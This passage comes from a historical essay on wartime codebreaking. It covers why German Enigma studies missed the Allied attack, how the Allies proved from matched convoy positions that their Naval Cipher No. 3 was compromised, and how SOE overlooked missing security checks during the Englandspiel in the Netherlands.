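However, newspaper substitution puzzles have even more keys. Each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter throughout the puzzle, so there are 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. That is nearly 4,000 times as many as Enigma has, yet people solve these puzzles with a pencil. Suppose a solver guesses that one passage reads WEATHER REPORT. The guess contains eight different letters, so it fixes eight letters of the key and leaves only the other 18 to arrange. A correct guess leaves only one in every 63 billion keys, without the solver having to try any of them individually. If the guess is wrong, the solver will probably notice, for instance because the three Es do not all correspond to the same letter in the puzzle.

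Enigma is harder because it changes the substitution with every letter, but a codebreaker can still use a guess to eliminate many settings at once. He picks a rotor order and starting position and assumes that A is plugged to K. Together with the guessed text, this implies other plug connections, which imply more. If they eventually require A to be plugged to T as well, the assumption was false. The contradiction eliminates all of the roughly 4.6 trillion plugboard arrangements that pair A with K for that rotor order and starting position. If all 26 possibilities for A fail, he can discard that combination of rotor order and starting position.

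The ring settings make little difference over a short passage, so a codebreaker has about a million combinations of rotor order and position to test (60 × 17,576). The British built electrical machines called bombes to run these tests, and the first came into service in 1940. The German navy had assumed that the enemy would capture Enigma machines and had relied on the plugboard to protect its messages even then. The plugboard accounted for most of the possible keys, but it was also the part of the key that a codebreaker could work out most efficiently from a good guess at the message's text.

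### Studies that came close

The army's cryptanalysts made some progress towards breaking Enigma themselves. *Information on the Enigma cipher machine found in the War Diary* (2017) reproduces entries by the army's codebreaking unit, which also tested German ciphers. Early in 1941 the unit rechecked the studies from the winter of 1939–40 and confirmed their conclusions. Its members then attacked parts of the machine separately, assuming each time that the enemy knew the rotor wiring.

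| Date in 1941 | What the attacker was also assumed to know | What he could find | Enciphered text needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | That the machine had no plugboard | Rotor and ring positions | at least 50 letters |
| April | The plug connections | Rotor order, rotor and ring positions | about 60 letters |
| July | Rotor order, rotor and ring positions | The plug connections | about 200 letters |

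To find the rotor positions, the cryptanalysts typed the letter E repeatedly and wrote the output on a long strip. They slid the intercepted message along the strip until 15 to 20% of the letters matched. E makes up roughly that share of German text, so the matching stretch showed the rotor positions.

By July 1941 the unit could find either the rotor settings or the plugboard connections if it already knew the other. A real attacker would know neither, and the diary entries describe no method for finding both together. Progress then slowed. Leave and basic training interrupted the work in October, and in November the specialist writing up one of the studies had to spend much of his time supervising an English prisoner. In August 1942 the unit suspended another Enigma study because it had more urgent tasks.

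In May 1943 the unit noted that no single person knew everything its members had done on Enigma, and it started a summary that it expected to take several months. That month it also examined whether an enemy could solve the machine from depths. It put the chance of an easy solution below 1% as long as the army sent no more than 100,000 letters in one key. It judged that lining up the messages would take too much labour, both with existing punched-card equipment and with a device the army was developing. It was still considering how much this would change if the enemy had much better machines.

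The Allies did have better machines, and they did not need depths when they had guessed text. A prisoner in North Africa told the Germans that the British and Americans shared a very large "park" of punched-card equipment, but according to Meyer nobody followed this up. The army unit also knew from its own work that some Enigma traffic was readable. In June 1943 it broke into messages that Croatia, a German ally, sent on the commercial model, which had no plugboard, and it expected to read them regularly.

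By 1944 the army thought its Enigma could be broken with a depth of only four messages if the enemy had extensive mechanical aids. Earlier German studies had put the figure at about 30. But the army was mainly studying how a traitor might help the enemy. It calculated that a cipher clerk could give away the day's key by choosing just five message settings in a prearranged way, and that the office checking the traffic would not notice.

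Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein came closest to the Allied method. The navy, worried by its U-boat losses, assigned him to study its Enigma in July 1944, when he knew nothing about the machine. He started with two officers and ten men, and later had only two capable assistants. Within six months he had shown that an attacker who guessed the plaintext of a passage could use it to recover the key. Meyer says the passage was 50 letters long, while Weierud and Zabell, citing Frowein's interrogation in July 1945, say 25. The navy decorated him and ordered a change to the rotors, but the change came too late to affect the war.

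It is hard to argue that the weakness was beyond German abilities. Frowein, a beginner with a small staff, found it in half a year after he was asked to look.

### The adjustable notch ring

Frowein thought the naval machine's main weakness was that its right-hand rotor moved the next one only once in each full turn. On an ordinary Enigma, the right-hand rotor moved one step with every letter, and a single notch on its ring pushed the middle rotor forward once every 26 letters. The left-hand rotor hardly moved. A codebreaker testing a short guess could therefore usually assume that only the right-hand rotor had moved.

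Fritz Menzer, a cipher designer at the armed forces high command, had already invented a remedy, the *Lückenfüllerwalze*, a rotor with a ring whose notches the user could set. It would have made the other rotors move at irregular intervals, so a codebreaker would have had to work out when they moved as well as where they started. The rotor fitted into the existing machine, and by February 1943 the Enigma manufacturer Heimsoeth & Rinke was ready to produce it.

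Meyer writes that the Germans put off the decision because they still considered Enigma secure, but the army unit's diary records that they postponed it at meetings in May 1943 until test results were available. Both reasons may be true, since officers who trusted the machine had little reason to hurry the tests, and few armies would want to send thousands of untested rotors to the front.

The question came up again at security conferences between November 1944 and January 1945, where participants worried that the military Enigma had not changed throughout the war. This time they approved the new rotor. A factory had nearly finished an order of 12,000 rotors when the war ended. If each machine took three, that would have been enough for 4,000 of the more than 30,000 Enigmas Germany had probably built.

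Under interrogation, Buggisch listed five weaknesses of the army Enigma. Its right-hand rotor moved uniformly, and the other two moved too seldom. He also wanted more than three rotors in the machine, more than five to choose from, and a reflector that the operator could rewire. An American report of 1946, quoted by Weierud and Zabell, agreed and added that correcting any one of these weaknesses could easily have defeated the Allied codebreakers. That claim is too strong, because the U-boats' Enigma had a fourth rotor and a larger choice of rotors, and the Allies still read it after a delay. The air force did introduce a rewirable reflector, 15 years after the makers first proposed one, but used it incorrectly, and the Allies solved it. Irregular rotor movement seems the most promising remedy, although it never had a full trial in service.

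### Six organizations and their secrets

Germany had six major cryptologic organizations, which served the armed forces high command, the army, the navy, the air force, the Foreign Office and the Nazi leadership. They cooperated little, so a warning in one often did not help the others. After the army stopped enciphering the message setting twice, the air force kept doing so on one key during the Norwegian campaign, which ended in June 1940. The navy still did so in several cases until mid-1944.

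Secrecy rules made this worse. A 1940 directive from Hitler restricted secrets to those who needed them. According to Meyer, the armed forces high command therefore never learned of the Abwehr's 1943 report that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. Meyer also thinks the navy did not know about the Wicher affair, although he mentions that naval representatives attended some of the interrogations of Polish prisoners. If the navy did know, it had even less excuse for calling a break merely "tentative" that August.

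The army also refused to let its cryptanalysts examine real German messages. Walter Fricke, a mathematician who worked on German ciphers, told his interrogators that he and his colleagues never learned how troops used the systems issued to them. They could calculate how much of a message's text an attacker would need to guess, but they could not see how often operators sent predictable messages that were easy to guess. Their security studies therefore assumed that everybody used Enigma correctly.

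The army's communications staff made the decisions, even when the cryptanalysts had a definite finding. In 1942 the cryptanalysts reported that all the army's hand ciphers were solvable. The staff replied that Germany had won all its battles so far with those ciphers and that there was no need to burden the troops with new ones. In October 1944 the armed forces high command took over developing and testing the army's ciphers.

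### Blindness or misplaced suspicion

Ratcliff attributes Enigma's defeat less to a technical flaw than to the failure of a whole intelligence system. She argues that German officers had a blind spot about the machine and would not admit mistakes or accept help in investigating them. This is a good explanation of why Kempe could hold back the best evidence, why nobody had an overview of the army's own research, and why the notch ring could be delayed. It is less convincing about the researchers themselves, since several of them saw the machine's weaknesses clearly.

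Meyer argues that the Germans grew more suspicious from 1943 but wrongly blamed the betrayal or capture of keys. His reading better explains what they did next. They investigated everyone who could get near the keys and spread their traffic over so many keys that losing one would expose little. In Italy alone they had 11 in use at once. They also had reason to suspect a traitor, because they had learned from documents found in Paris that a man in their own high command had sold the keys of another cipher to the French in the early 1930s, and they never traced him.

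Meyer's best evidence is the contrast between Enigma and the cipher teleprinter that the Allies called Tunny. The Allies read Tunny in great volume, but the Germans had no captured decrypts or spy reports to make them suspicious, and they never lost confidence in it. They worried much more about another teleprinter cipher, which was harder to break, because the enemy had captured a machine. If German officers had simply failed to see the threat of codebreaking, they should have been equally relaxed about all three machines. They seem to have responded more to news that the enemy had captured a machine or read its messages than to analysis of its design.

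Cryptographers routinely ask what a well-equipped enemy could do, and the German army's had considered special deciphering machines as early as the Wicher inquiry. Meyer therefore goes too far when he takes the army's 1944 studies of mechanical attacks as a sign that it had "more than an inkling" of the Allied machines. He is more persuasive in observing that senior German officials told interrogators after the war that Enigma was unbreakable, while junior staff were less sure and the war diary records doubts. Ratcliff's account fits the senior officials better, and they were the ones who decided whether to change the machine.

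Captain Bonatz, the former head of the B-Dienst, still denied in 1970 that the Allies had regularly read Enigma. He accepted that they had captured machines from U-boats but insisted that the navy had taken every necessary precaution against that. He said former enemy specialists had confirmed to him that the naval Enigma was secure. He also argued that any break would have shown up in the Allied signals his service was deciphering. Those signals did include an American estimate of U-843's position that came from a break, but an estimate from a good radio bearing would have looked the same.

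## How the Allies proved that their own convoy cipher was being read

While the Allies were reading Enigma, the B-Dienst was reading Naval Cipher No. 3, which the British, Canadian and American navies used to route convoys across the North Atlantic. Both sides therefore had to explain how the enemy kept finding their vessels. In the spring of 1943, while the German navy still blamed radar and trusted Enigma, the Allies proved that the Germans were reading No. 3 and replaced it.

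### A cipher with too much traffic

No. 3 disguised messages in two steps. The operator looked up each word or phrase in a codebook, which gave him a group of four figures. He then subtracted that group from the next group in a printed table, digit by digit and without borrowing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the book gives 4821 for "convoy" and the table gives 7305. The operator sends 3584, and the recipient, who has the same table, subtracts 3584 from 7305 to get 4821.

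The cipher becomes vulnerable when a second message uses the same place in the table. If its code group is 1067, the operator sends 6348. A codebreaker who subtracts 3584 from 6348 gets 3864, which is also 4821 minus 1067. The subtraction cancels the number from the table and leaves only the difference between two code groups. Convoy messages helped codebreakers reconstruct the codebook because they repeatedly announced the same things, such as sailings, routes and meeting points for stragglers.

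More traffic meant more overlaps of this kind. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945) describes a steep rise in traffic once the United States entered the war. The British added a separate table for the North Atlantic in April 1942, and by February 1943 they were changing tables every ten days. In December 1942 they also began disguising the group that showed where in the table a message started. This may have worked for a while, because the U-boat command seems to have had no useful decrypts about North Atlantic convoys for three weeks up to mid-January. But the codebook stayed the same, so the entries the Germans had already recovered helped them attack each new table.

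Behrens (1954), in *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication*, used the U-boat command's captured war diary to estimate the damage. The diary mentions usable decrypts about 21 of the 79 convoys that crossed the North Atlantic between January and May 1943. For convoys with no such mention, Behrens calculated that each U-boat effectively searched 1,900 square miles a day. He then estimated how many convoys the boats would have found without decrypts in the periods he studied, which ran from July 1942 to March 1944 with a gap in the summer of 1943:

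*search rate × U-boat days × average number of convoys at sea ÷ area of ocean*

That is 1,900 × 18,666 × 6.6 ÷ 3,000,000, or about 78 convoys. The boats found 91. At the 2.56 sinkings per contact they achieved without decrypts, 78 contacts would have led to about 199 sinkings instead of 263. The difference of 64 is a rough estimate. The Germans sent their boats after the convoys they had read about, which made their search for the others look less effective than it could have been. But decrypts probably also contributed to some contacts that the diary doesn't attribute to them.

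### Orders that changed too quickly

U-boat orders that winter often told the boats to expect a convoy. The Atlantic Section of the US Navy's OP-20-G read these orders in Washington but at first could conclude little from them. OP-20-G's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence* points out that an industrious enemy could learn sailing dates and cycles in many ways, and that the convoys did not keep radio silence. Many of the expected convoys also failed to appear.

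The orders sent on the night of 18 February were harder to explain. The U-boat command had been waiting for an eastbound convoy. Between 23:22 and 23:49 it rearranged two groups of boats to meet a westbound one, ON 166, and formed a third group to block any detour to the south. Over the previous two days the Allies had used Naval Cipher No. 3 to send ON 166 three changes of route. The first would have taken it almost through the middle of one of the new patrol lines. The third group found the convoy on the 20th, and ON 166 lost 15 ships.

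OP-20-G's *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5* records that on 26 February the section sent a memorandum about these orders to the headquarters of Admiral Ernest King, commander of the US Fleet. The section's commanding officer also reported in person the fear of a compromise. The speed of the changes was good evidence that the Germans had just learned something, but it did not show how they had learned it.

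The next clue ruled out one of the alternatives, that a U-boat had sighted the convoy. On 13 March the Allies ordered convoy HX 229 to turn due east when it reached a point off Newfoundland. At 12:14 the next day the U-boat command was still arranging its Raubgraf group to catch a convoy heading north-east. At 18:47 it suddenly sent the group east at high speed, and soon told the boats to look for an eastbound convoy. Between 12:14 and 18:47, five of the boats had transmitted, but they reported only aircraft or their own positions. The first report of smoke on the horizon came more than four hours after the change of plan.

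Even so, the new patrol lines lay a few miles too far north, and a boat on its way to refuel found the convoy by accident. The section thought the Germans had read only part of the order. That is plausible, but it weakened the case, since a lucky guess would also have missed by a few miles.

The section came closest to early proof with TO 2, a convoy bound for Trinidad. On 22 March it read a German message that gave the convoy's speed as 13 knots and listed three points on its route. It told King's headquarters the same day that the description was accurate, but it could check this only against the headquarters' own position estimates. Much later it found a dispatch from Gibraltar, sent in No. 3, that gave the same speed and, to within about ten miles, the same three points. The British traced the leak to two other dispatches in No. 3, neither of which was in the Washington files. If the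 section had been able to see all three dispatches in March, it might have proved its case then.

### Convoy HX 237

On 8 May the section's wall chart showed HX 237 passing safely south of a long patrol line formed by the groups Rhein and Elbe. The section then temporarily lost the ability to read current U-boat messages. The next afternoon Allied direction finders located short U-boat signals in the convoy's path, and their length suggested that they were sighting reports. No other boats were in the area, so Rhein and Elbe must have dashed south-east.

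When the codebreakers could read the traffic again, they concentrated on three messages in the officers' double encipherment, known as Offizier. They guessed that the text would include *Ein erwarteter Geleitzug* ("an expected convoy") and tried grammatical variations of the phrase until they got in. They then searched for an Allied message that matched the first of the three, and found one from W6, an escort group:

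| | Escort group W6 to the Canadian command | U-boat command to Rhein and Elbe |
|---|---|---|
| Date of message | 6 May | 7 May |
| Time of the convoy's position | 21:30 GMT, 6 May | 23:30 German time, 6 May (21:30 GMT) |
| Position | 43°56′N, 48°27′W | Grid square centred on 43°57′N, 48°25′W |
| Course | 131° (south-east) | Not precisely known, "apparently eastward" |
| Speed | 9.5 knots | 9.3 knots |

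The Germans gave positions by naming a square on a grid, and the smallest squares were about six nautical miles across. The centre of the square they named was less than two miles from the convoy's reported position at exactly the same minute.

Direction finding is the most serious rival explanation, because the escort had to use its radio to send the report. Suppose that a fix from distant stations could be off by up to 30 miles north or south and 30 miles east or west. It could then land anywhere in an area 60 miles on each side, which contains 100 of the small squares, so it would land in the right one about one time in 100. A decrypt would nearly always give the right square. On these invented but fairly generous figures, the likelihood ratio is close to 100, which is enough on its own to raise a suspicion of 5% to about 84%. A single fix also gives no speed. The Germans could have guessed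 one, but later that year they were assuming that HX convoys made 204 miles a day, or 8.5 knots.

The other possible sources fit the evidence less well. The convoy was far beyond the range of German aircraft, and no U-boat reported it until 9 May. An agent in port could have reported when it sailed, but the Allies had changed its route at sea, and an agent ashore could not have known its position at 21:30 on a particular evening.

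A traitor with access to the dispatch would have known both the position and the course, but the Germans did not have the course. A codebreaker who has recovered only part of a codebook often has such gaps. A traitor would probably also have betrayed messages in several ciphers, but nearly all the leaks the Allies traced in the first half of 1943 came from No. 3.

The second message, sent early on 9 May, told the boats that "according to sure report" the convoy was further south and further ahead than the command had assumed. The command had ordered a sweep to the north-east the previous evening, but now cancelled it and sent the boats south-east at top speed. The section was confident that this report also came from a decrypt, but several dispatches would have supplied the information, and it could not tell which one had.

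The third message gave another group the convoy's expected position at 16:00 German time on 11 May. The Allies had broadcast a rendezvous for stragglers, set for the same time and less than four miles from that position. As at Tarafal Bay, direction finding could not have revealed a future meeting place, although a U-boat that had regained contact with the convoy could have helped the Germans predict its course. However, the only copy of the Allied message the section could find was in a lower-grade British code, used because a tug had strayed and nobody knew which codebooks it carried. The match was strong evidence that the Germans were reading Allied messages, but it did not show which system they had broken.

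### Why proof took until May

The section had to match a German message to a single Allied dispatch. It converted the times and positions to the same form, looked for every dispatch that could have supplied the details, and noted the cipher used for each. This work required access to Allied files, but the section had struggled to get even daily estimates of convoy positions and did not receive the orders that changed convoy routes. After reading the first HX 237 message, it searched for several days without success, until King's submarine tracking room got it access to the files of the department that routed convoys.

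Those files were incomplete, and OP-20-G doubted that a full record of Allied transmissions existed anywhere. British, Canadian and American commands repeated one another's messages, and nobody seemed to know how many times they had sent a given piece of information or in which ciphers. OP-20-G's *Case of Presumed and Confirmed Compromise* gives an example from February, when the Germans reported a convoy's position off north-west Africa. Washington had a dispatch with the same information, sent on the American cipher machine, but no copy of the one Gibraltar had sent in No. 3. An investigator who relied on the file could have wrongly blamed the machine. OP-20-G avoided this mistake because it did not believe the machine had been broken. It was right, but its reasoning was uncomfortably similar to Berlin's.

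Decrypting German messages was also slow. The identifiable leaks all appeared in Offizier messages, which were even harder to break than ordinary U-boat traffic.

The British had evidence of their own. HyperWar Foundation's *Confirmed Cases of Allied Cipher Compromise in 1942* reproduces a list from June 1943 by GC&CS, the codebreaking organization at Bletchley Park. The list matches six dispatches sent in No. 3 during 1942 with German references to them 2 to 20 days later, but it does not show when the British made each match. The Independent's *Revealed*, a newspaper article about a television series, puts Bletchley's discovery of the break before 1 November 1942. According to OP-20-G, the British had recorded cases before May 1943 but had not acted on them. That is fair about the codebook, which stayed in use, but it leaves out the faster table changes and the disguised starting points.

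Replacing the codebook was a much bigger job, because the British had to print a new one and get it to ships and shore stations in several countries. They also had no spare edition to set aside for the Americans. In May 1943 they asked the US Navy to let American escorts in the North Atlantic use the ordinary British ciphers, to reduce the load on No. 3, but the Americans refused.

King's headquarters accepted the HX 237 evidence, and the British reached the same conclusion. They proposed weekly table changes for June as a stopgap. Meanwhile the leaks increased, with 22 confirmed or presumed cases between 1 May and 10 June. On 8 June the Germans passed on the patrol positions of the American submarines *Hake*, *Haddo* and *Herring*, identifying them by name. The positions had come from a dispatch three days earlier. On 10 June, 104 days after the first memorandum, the Allies replaced Naval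 Cipher No. 3 with No. 5.

OP-20-G presents the change as a consequence of the continuing leaks. According to the Admiralty, however, it had already planned to introduce No. 5 for British use on 1 June, and later agreed with the US Navy that No. 5 should replace No. 3 on the same day. The new cipher was already in preparation before the proof, since the Allies could hardly have printed and distributed the book in the few weeks that followed. The evidence probably did strengthen the case against relying on stopgaps.

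### The same problem with No. 5

U-boats largely left the North Atlantic convoys alone that summer, so the section could not tell whether No. 5 was safe. On 16 September the U-boat command told a new group to expect an "ONS" convoy from the 21st and an "ON" convoy from the 23rd. Both convoys were at sea, and their escorts had sent reports in No. 5. The section promptly warned King's headquarters, but the British replied that the Germans could have worked out the sailing pattern from lower-grade messages and call signs.

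Both sides had a point. Most convoys were using standard routes, so the Germans could predict a good deal about their movements from the date. But Behrens concludes from the U-boat command's diary that the Germans had broken part of Cipher No. 5 by then.

In October the command told U-boats that an eastbound convoy would be in a certain square at noon on the 20th. The square was more than 50 miles across, so the match was much looser than the one for HX 237. But convoy HX 261 was well south of the standard routes, and an escort's message in cipher No. 5 had put the convoy's noon rendezvous for stragglers inside that square. The British agreed that the Germans had read the message.

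In November the Allies changed the route of convoy SC 146 and sent a separate route for its stragglers in the same dispatch. The Germans passed on three points to their U-boats. Two closely matched the stragglers' route, and the third was more than 60 miles off, perhaps because the Germans had misread it. They then estimated the convoy's position as if it were on the stragglers' route. This wrong estimate strengthened the evidence that they were reading the cipher, because someone who had read only the end of the dispatch would have made the same error, whereas a sighting or a radio bearing would have pointed to the convoy itself.

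This time the Germans got much less out of the cipher. According to Behrens, they could read only stragglers' routes and early meeting points. In November the Allies began using a shared cipher machine in the North Atlantic, and they replaced No. 5 at the end of the year.

### What the Germans could not see

The Allies could read the orders that the Germans based on decrypted Allied messages, which was a great advantage. A German bulletin captured in 1944 allowed officers to radio such intelligence only in exceptional cases, and required them to paraphrase it and leave out the source. But the U-boat command sent its captains times, grid squares and speeds. OP-20-G admits that it might never have proved the compromise if the Germans had followed their own rules more carefully.

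The Germans had a similar source, since they sometimes read Allied estimates of their U-boats' positions in No. 3. But the Allies could often have made those estimates from a good radio bearing, as with the later estimate of U-843's position. So a German investigator using the same method would have had a harder time, even with good files and an open mind.

The Allies also handled the investigation better in some respects. The section kept its suspicious cases together and reexamined the old ones when it gained access to more files. It had not designed the cipher, and the US Navy already disliked the British codebooks, so its investigators had less to lose by finding a break than Maertens did. The British had warned their fleet in 1941 that it was no longer entirely true that their high-grade ciphers were unbreakable.

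The Allies were still slow to act on what they suspected. By late March the section had three suspicious convoy operations and the British probably had some of their 1942 matches, but the US Navy wanted a match with a particular dispatch before it would accept that the cipher was broken. The Admiralty wrote after the war that it had assumed by April that the Germans must have recovered many groups from the codebook. Although it knew the cipher had been broken when it wrote this, the reason it gave was the amount of traffic sent using the tables, which it could count without reading any German messages.

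## British agents in the Netherlands and the missing security checks

The Special Operations Executive (SOE) was the British service for sabotage and armed resistance in occupied Europe. Its radio operators could leave an agreed *security check* out of their messages to signal that the enemy had caught them. A captured operator in the Netherlands did this in March 1942, but SOE kept parachuting agents to German reception parties for more than a year.

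### A true check and a bluff

A security check was a small agreed feature of a message, usually a deliberate error. Becker and Becker (2024), in *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen*, quote a 1949 British Foreign Office letter explaining that each operator had a true check and a bluff check. To take an invented example, an operator's bluff check might be to misspell "stop", and his true check to get the tenth letter of every message wrong. If interrogators demanded his check, he could give them the bluff and keep misspelling "stop", but send the tenth letter correctly. London would then know that he was a prisoner.

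A security check had already worked for MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. In February 1942 the Germans arrested one of its agents in the Netherlands, Willem van der Reyden, and made him transmit. He left out his check, and MI6 broke off contact, according to TracesOfWar's *England game*.

### Lauwers's transmitter

Huub Lauwers, an SOE radio operator, parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941 with a saboteur, Thijs Taconis. The Germans caught both men in early March 1942, after an informer gave Lauwers away. Hermann Giskes of the Abwehr and Joseph Schreieder of the German security police then used Lauwers's radio to deceive London. SOE's instructions allowed him to transmit for his captors to avoid torture or worse, as long as he left out his security check. He later told a Dutch parliamentary inquiry that he had always followed these instructions.

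SOE told Lauwers to prepare for another agent. The Independent gives the man's code name as "Watercress" and his arrival date as 27 March, three weeks after Lauwers's arrest. The Germans captured him too. This deception became known as the *Englandspiel*, or "England game".

The German deception grew because SOE used existing radio links to arrange the next arrivals. From mid-1942, SOE sent dozens of agents to organize secret armies that would support an Allied invasion. Nearly all expected to meet Dutch resistance members but met the German security police instead. Their radios and codes gave the Germans more links with London, and the Germans eventually controlled 18 transmitters, according to *Mission not accomplished*, Judd's (2002) review of the official history by M. R. D. Foot.

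### Why London let the omissions pass

The Foreign Office's letter gives three reasons why SOE did not draw the right conclusion in 1942. Atmospheric interference garbled many messages from the Netherlands, so SOE often could not tell whether a check was missing. Agents found the system hard to understand, and many forgot their instructions. SOE had also learned from experience in other countries not to treat a missing check as decisive.

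All three are plausible, but Lauwers disputed the claim about training. He testified that his instructors had stressed the check as the way for an agent to show that he was not transmitting freely. London could also have compared his messages from before and after his arrest. If he had used the check before his arrest and then stopped, forgetfulness was a poor explanation. The agents whom the Germans caught on landing had sent no earlier messages to compare, but SOE could still have asked whether operators in the Netherlands omitted their checks more often than operators elsewhere.

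SOE's experience elsewhere was also a doubtful guide. Van der Mandele, an economist who has written about the affair, cites Foot as saying that other SOE sections missed signs that the enemy was running their agents' radios. Some of the missing security checks that SOE remembered as harmless may therefore have been real warnings.

A security check is useful only if free operators rarely leave it out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a free operator's message arrives without a readable check one time in four, and a prisoner's nearly always does. A missing check then has a likelihood ratio of about 4 and raises a 5% suspicion to about 17%. That is far from proof, but it is a good reason to delay a parachute drop while somebody investigates. If free operators forget half the time, the ratio falls to about 2. Forgiving every omission weakens the check further, because operators then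 have less reason to take care over it. SOE had a check designed to reveal capture, but it had accepted an innocent explanation for a missing one, and a captured operator had no agreed way to make clear that he had left it out as a warning.

The Independent reports that SOE radioed one operator about his missing security check. The Germans were reading his incoming messages, so the reminder could have shown them that the check he had given them was not the one London wanted.

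Lauwers also tried to warn London in the text of his telegrams. Popular accounts say that he inserted the letters CAU and GHT, for "caught". If he did, the Foreign Office's point about interference applies here too, since a clerk used to garbled messages would probably have mistaken the stray letters for garbling.

The Foreign Office also explained why the operators' sending styles had not alerted the British. Every operator has a recognizable way of sending Morse, so a skilled listener may notice when somebody else takes over. But many prisoners sent the German messages themselves, so a familiar style did not show that the operator was free. The British did not yet have a machine in use for measuring an operator's style.

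### Leo Marks's suspicions

Leo Marks, who was in charge of SOE's codes, later said he had noticed that the Dutch agents made no mistakes when they enciphered their messages. Agents in other countries did, because they were working in a hurry and in fear of arrest. Marks concluded that German cryptographers were enciphering the Dutch messages at a desk.

This should have troubled anyone who blamed the missing checks on carelessness. An operator might be careless about his check and meticulous about his cipher, but it is strange for a whole group to be both. (Interference doesn't remove the difficulty, since a message that arrives garbled can still have been enciphered correctly.)

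Marks also described two tests. In the first, a British operator ended an exchange with HH, for "Heil Hitler", as German operators usually did. The operator at the other end replied HH at once, as a German would from habit, whereas a free Dutch agent should have been puzzled. In the second, Marks sent an agent a message enciphered so badly that he thought only a trained cryptographer could read it, and he received a reply.

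The garbled message, like the false meeting place that the German navy could have tried, was a test for which the two explanations predicted different results. Its weakness is that Marks had to judge how much an agent could decipher unaided, and a determined man with plenty of time might have deciphered the message. The HH exchange is harder to explain away, although an operator might have copied what he heard.

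By his account, Marks reported his findings to a superior, who told him not to discuss them with anyone. In January 1943 he wrote to SOE's leaders that the Germans probably held all or nearly all of the agents in the Netherlands. Months passed before anyone acted, and nobody told the section that was sending the agents.

Marks published his memoir, *Between Silk and Cyanide*, in 1998, more than half a century later, and he comes out of it well. Clear-outs and a fire destroyed much of SOE's archive, so his conversations are hard to check. The warning signs are better documented. In May 1949 the Foreign Office privately concluded that several technical indications, each minor, should together have shown that something was wrong. Judd's summary of Foot's history also mentions missing safety signals, danger signals in the messages, suspicious locations and convenient coincidences. It seems safe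 to accept that SOE had the evidence, but the claim that Marks put it together by January 1943, and that his superior silenced him, rests mainly on his word.

### Agents who could not come home

London sometimes asked for an agent to return to Britain to report. The Germans could not send him, so they radioed that he had been in an accident. SOE accepted these stories. Accepting one or two would have been reasonable, since agents in occupied countries did have accidents. But SOE was relying on suspect radio messages to explain why it could not meet anyone who might confirm those messages.

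The Royal Air Force (RAF), which flew the agents in, noticed that its aircraft reached the Dutch dropping zones without opposition but suffered unusually heavy losses on the way back. In less than a year, it lost 12 aircraft on the return flight. If losses had been equally likely in either direction, the chance of all 12 happening on the return flight would have been about 1 in 4,000. German gunners and pilots had a reason to wait for the return flight if they wanted the agents and weapons to arrive. The RAF stopped these flights after May 1943 because of the losses, before SOE had accepted that its network was compromised.

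SOE's leaders had reasons to avoid that conclusion. MI6, the Foreign Office and the Air Ministry had obstructed the new service from the start, and its existence was questioned twice. Becker and Becker describe the resulting pressure for success as extraordinary. According to Judd's summary, Foot adds that SOE's senior staff were mostly occupied with other countries and that its instructors knew little about conditions in the Netherlands.

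The Foreign Office also acknowledged that people who run agents psychologically resist the idea that the enemy has caught their agents. It knew of cases in which they had kept trusting an agent against all the evidence.

### The warnings of 1943

Early in June 1943, a warning about SOE's Dutch operations reached the Air Ministry. On 23 June, MI6 received a telegram from the occupied Netherlands reporting that the Germans had arrested eight SOE parachutists. MI6 told the Dutch intelligence services in London, which told SOE. SOE investigated, but mainly questioned whether the source was reliable.

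A source in occupied territory could be mistaken or under German control. But SOE had no better grounds for trusting its own agents, because it heard from them only through radios that the Germans might also control. It needed evidence that did not come through those radios, and the telegram provided it.

In August two SOE agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from the prison at Haaren. They reached Switzerland, and London received a telegram from Bern reporting that the Germans had penetrated the entire Dutch network. SOE investigated again, this time with MI5 (the British security service) and MI6, and they established that something was badly wrong. SOE had been right to fear the consequences of admitting this, because military leaders responded by questioning whether it should continue to exist, and it only narrowly survived.

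### Dourlein and Ubbink under suspicion

The two men arrived in London in February 1944. They described the full extent of the disaster, but their interrogators from SOE, MI5 and MI6 suspected that the Germans had sent them, and the authorities eventually put them in Brixton Prison. Before they arrived, Giskes had posed as another SOE agent and radioed London that the two men had gone over to the Germans.

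Some suspicion of the two men was reasonable, because the British ran captured German agents themselves, knew that an escape could be staged, and were about to invade France. But Giskes's message should not have counted for much. A loyal agent in a free network would have sent that warning if the men were traitors, and the Germans would have sent the same warning if they controlled the network and the men were honest. The message was about equally likely in either case, a likelihood ratio of about 1, so the British had reason to believe it only if they already trusted the radio it came from.

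The interrogators also had to judge separately whether the report was true and whether the men were loyal. An investigation before the men arrived had largely confirmed the report, but a German agent could still have brought true information to win trust. It therefore made sense to keep the two men away from secrets about the invasion, even if everyone accepted that the network was lost, but imprisonment was a harsh way to do it. They remained in custody until after the Normandy landings in June. In 1949 the Foreign Office persuaded the chairman of the Dutch inquiry that SOE had not been responsible for their detention, but Becker and Becker find that SOE had played a decisive part.

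Giskes ended the deception on 1 April 1944 with a message addressed to "Messrs Blunt, Bingham and Successors Ltd", after the heads of SOE's Dutch section. Adam Matthew Publications' *Special Operations Executive, 1940-1946*, a guide to the SOE files, prints the message, in which Giskes complained that the British were now trying to do business without him, which was "rather unfair in view of our long and successful co-operation".

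According to Becker and Becker, the Germans captured 51 agents whom SOE had dropped into the Netherlands. A member of Parliament said that 54 British agents had been captured and 47 of them executed at the Mauthausen concentration camp, figures that the Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, called "substantially correct" (Hansard, 1953). The totals may differ because some counts include agents of other services, such as MI6. SOE learned of the executions only in June 1945, and how and where some of the other agents died is still unknown.

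### Treason or sacrifice

After the war, many people in the Netherlands could not believe that incompetence alone had caused such losses. Some accused Seymour Bingham, who had headed the Dutch section, of treason. The rumour came from Schreieder, who had told captured agents that a traitor named Bingham was working in London. Schreieder admitted after the war that he had invented this to break their resistance. Prisoners who had landed among waiting Germans had good reason to believe him. Van der Reyden, the MI6 agent, had also assumed that somebody had betrayed him, and told his interrogators a great deal as a result.

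The Dutch parliamentary inquiry, under Leendert Donker, found serious errors but no treason. It had questioned more than 200 Dutch witnesses on the secret services and their links with the occupied country. Its evidence about London was thinner. The Foreign Office chose which British officials Donker met in October 1949, told them they could withhold information, and had one of its staff sit in. Donker was also less interested in British treachery than in whether Dutch agents or authorities had betrayed their country.

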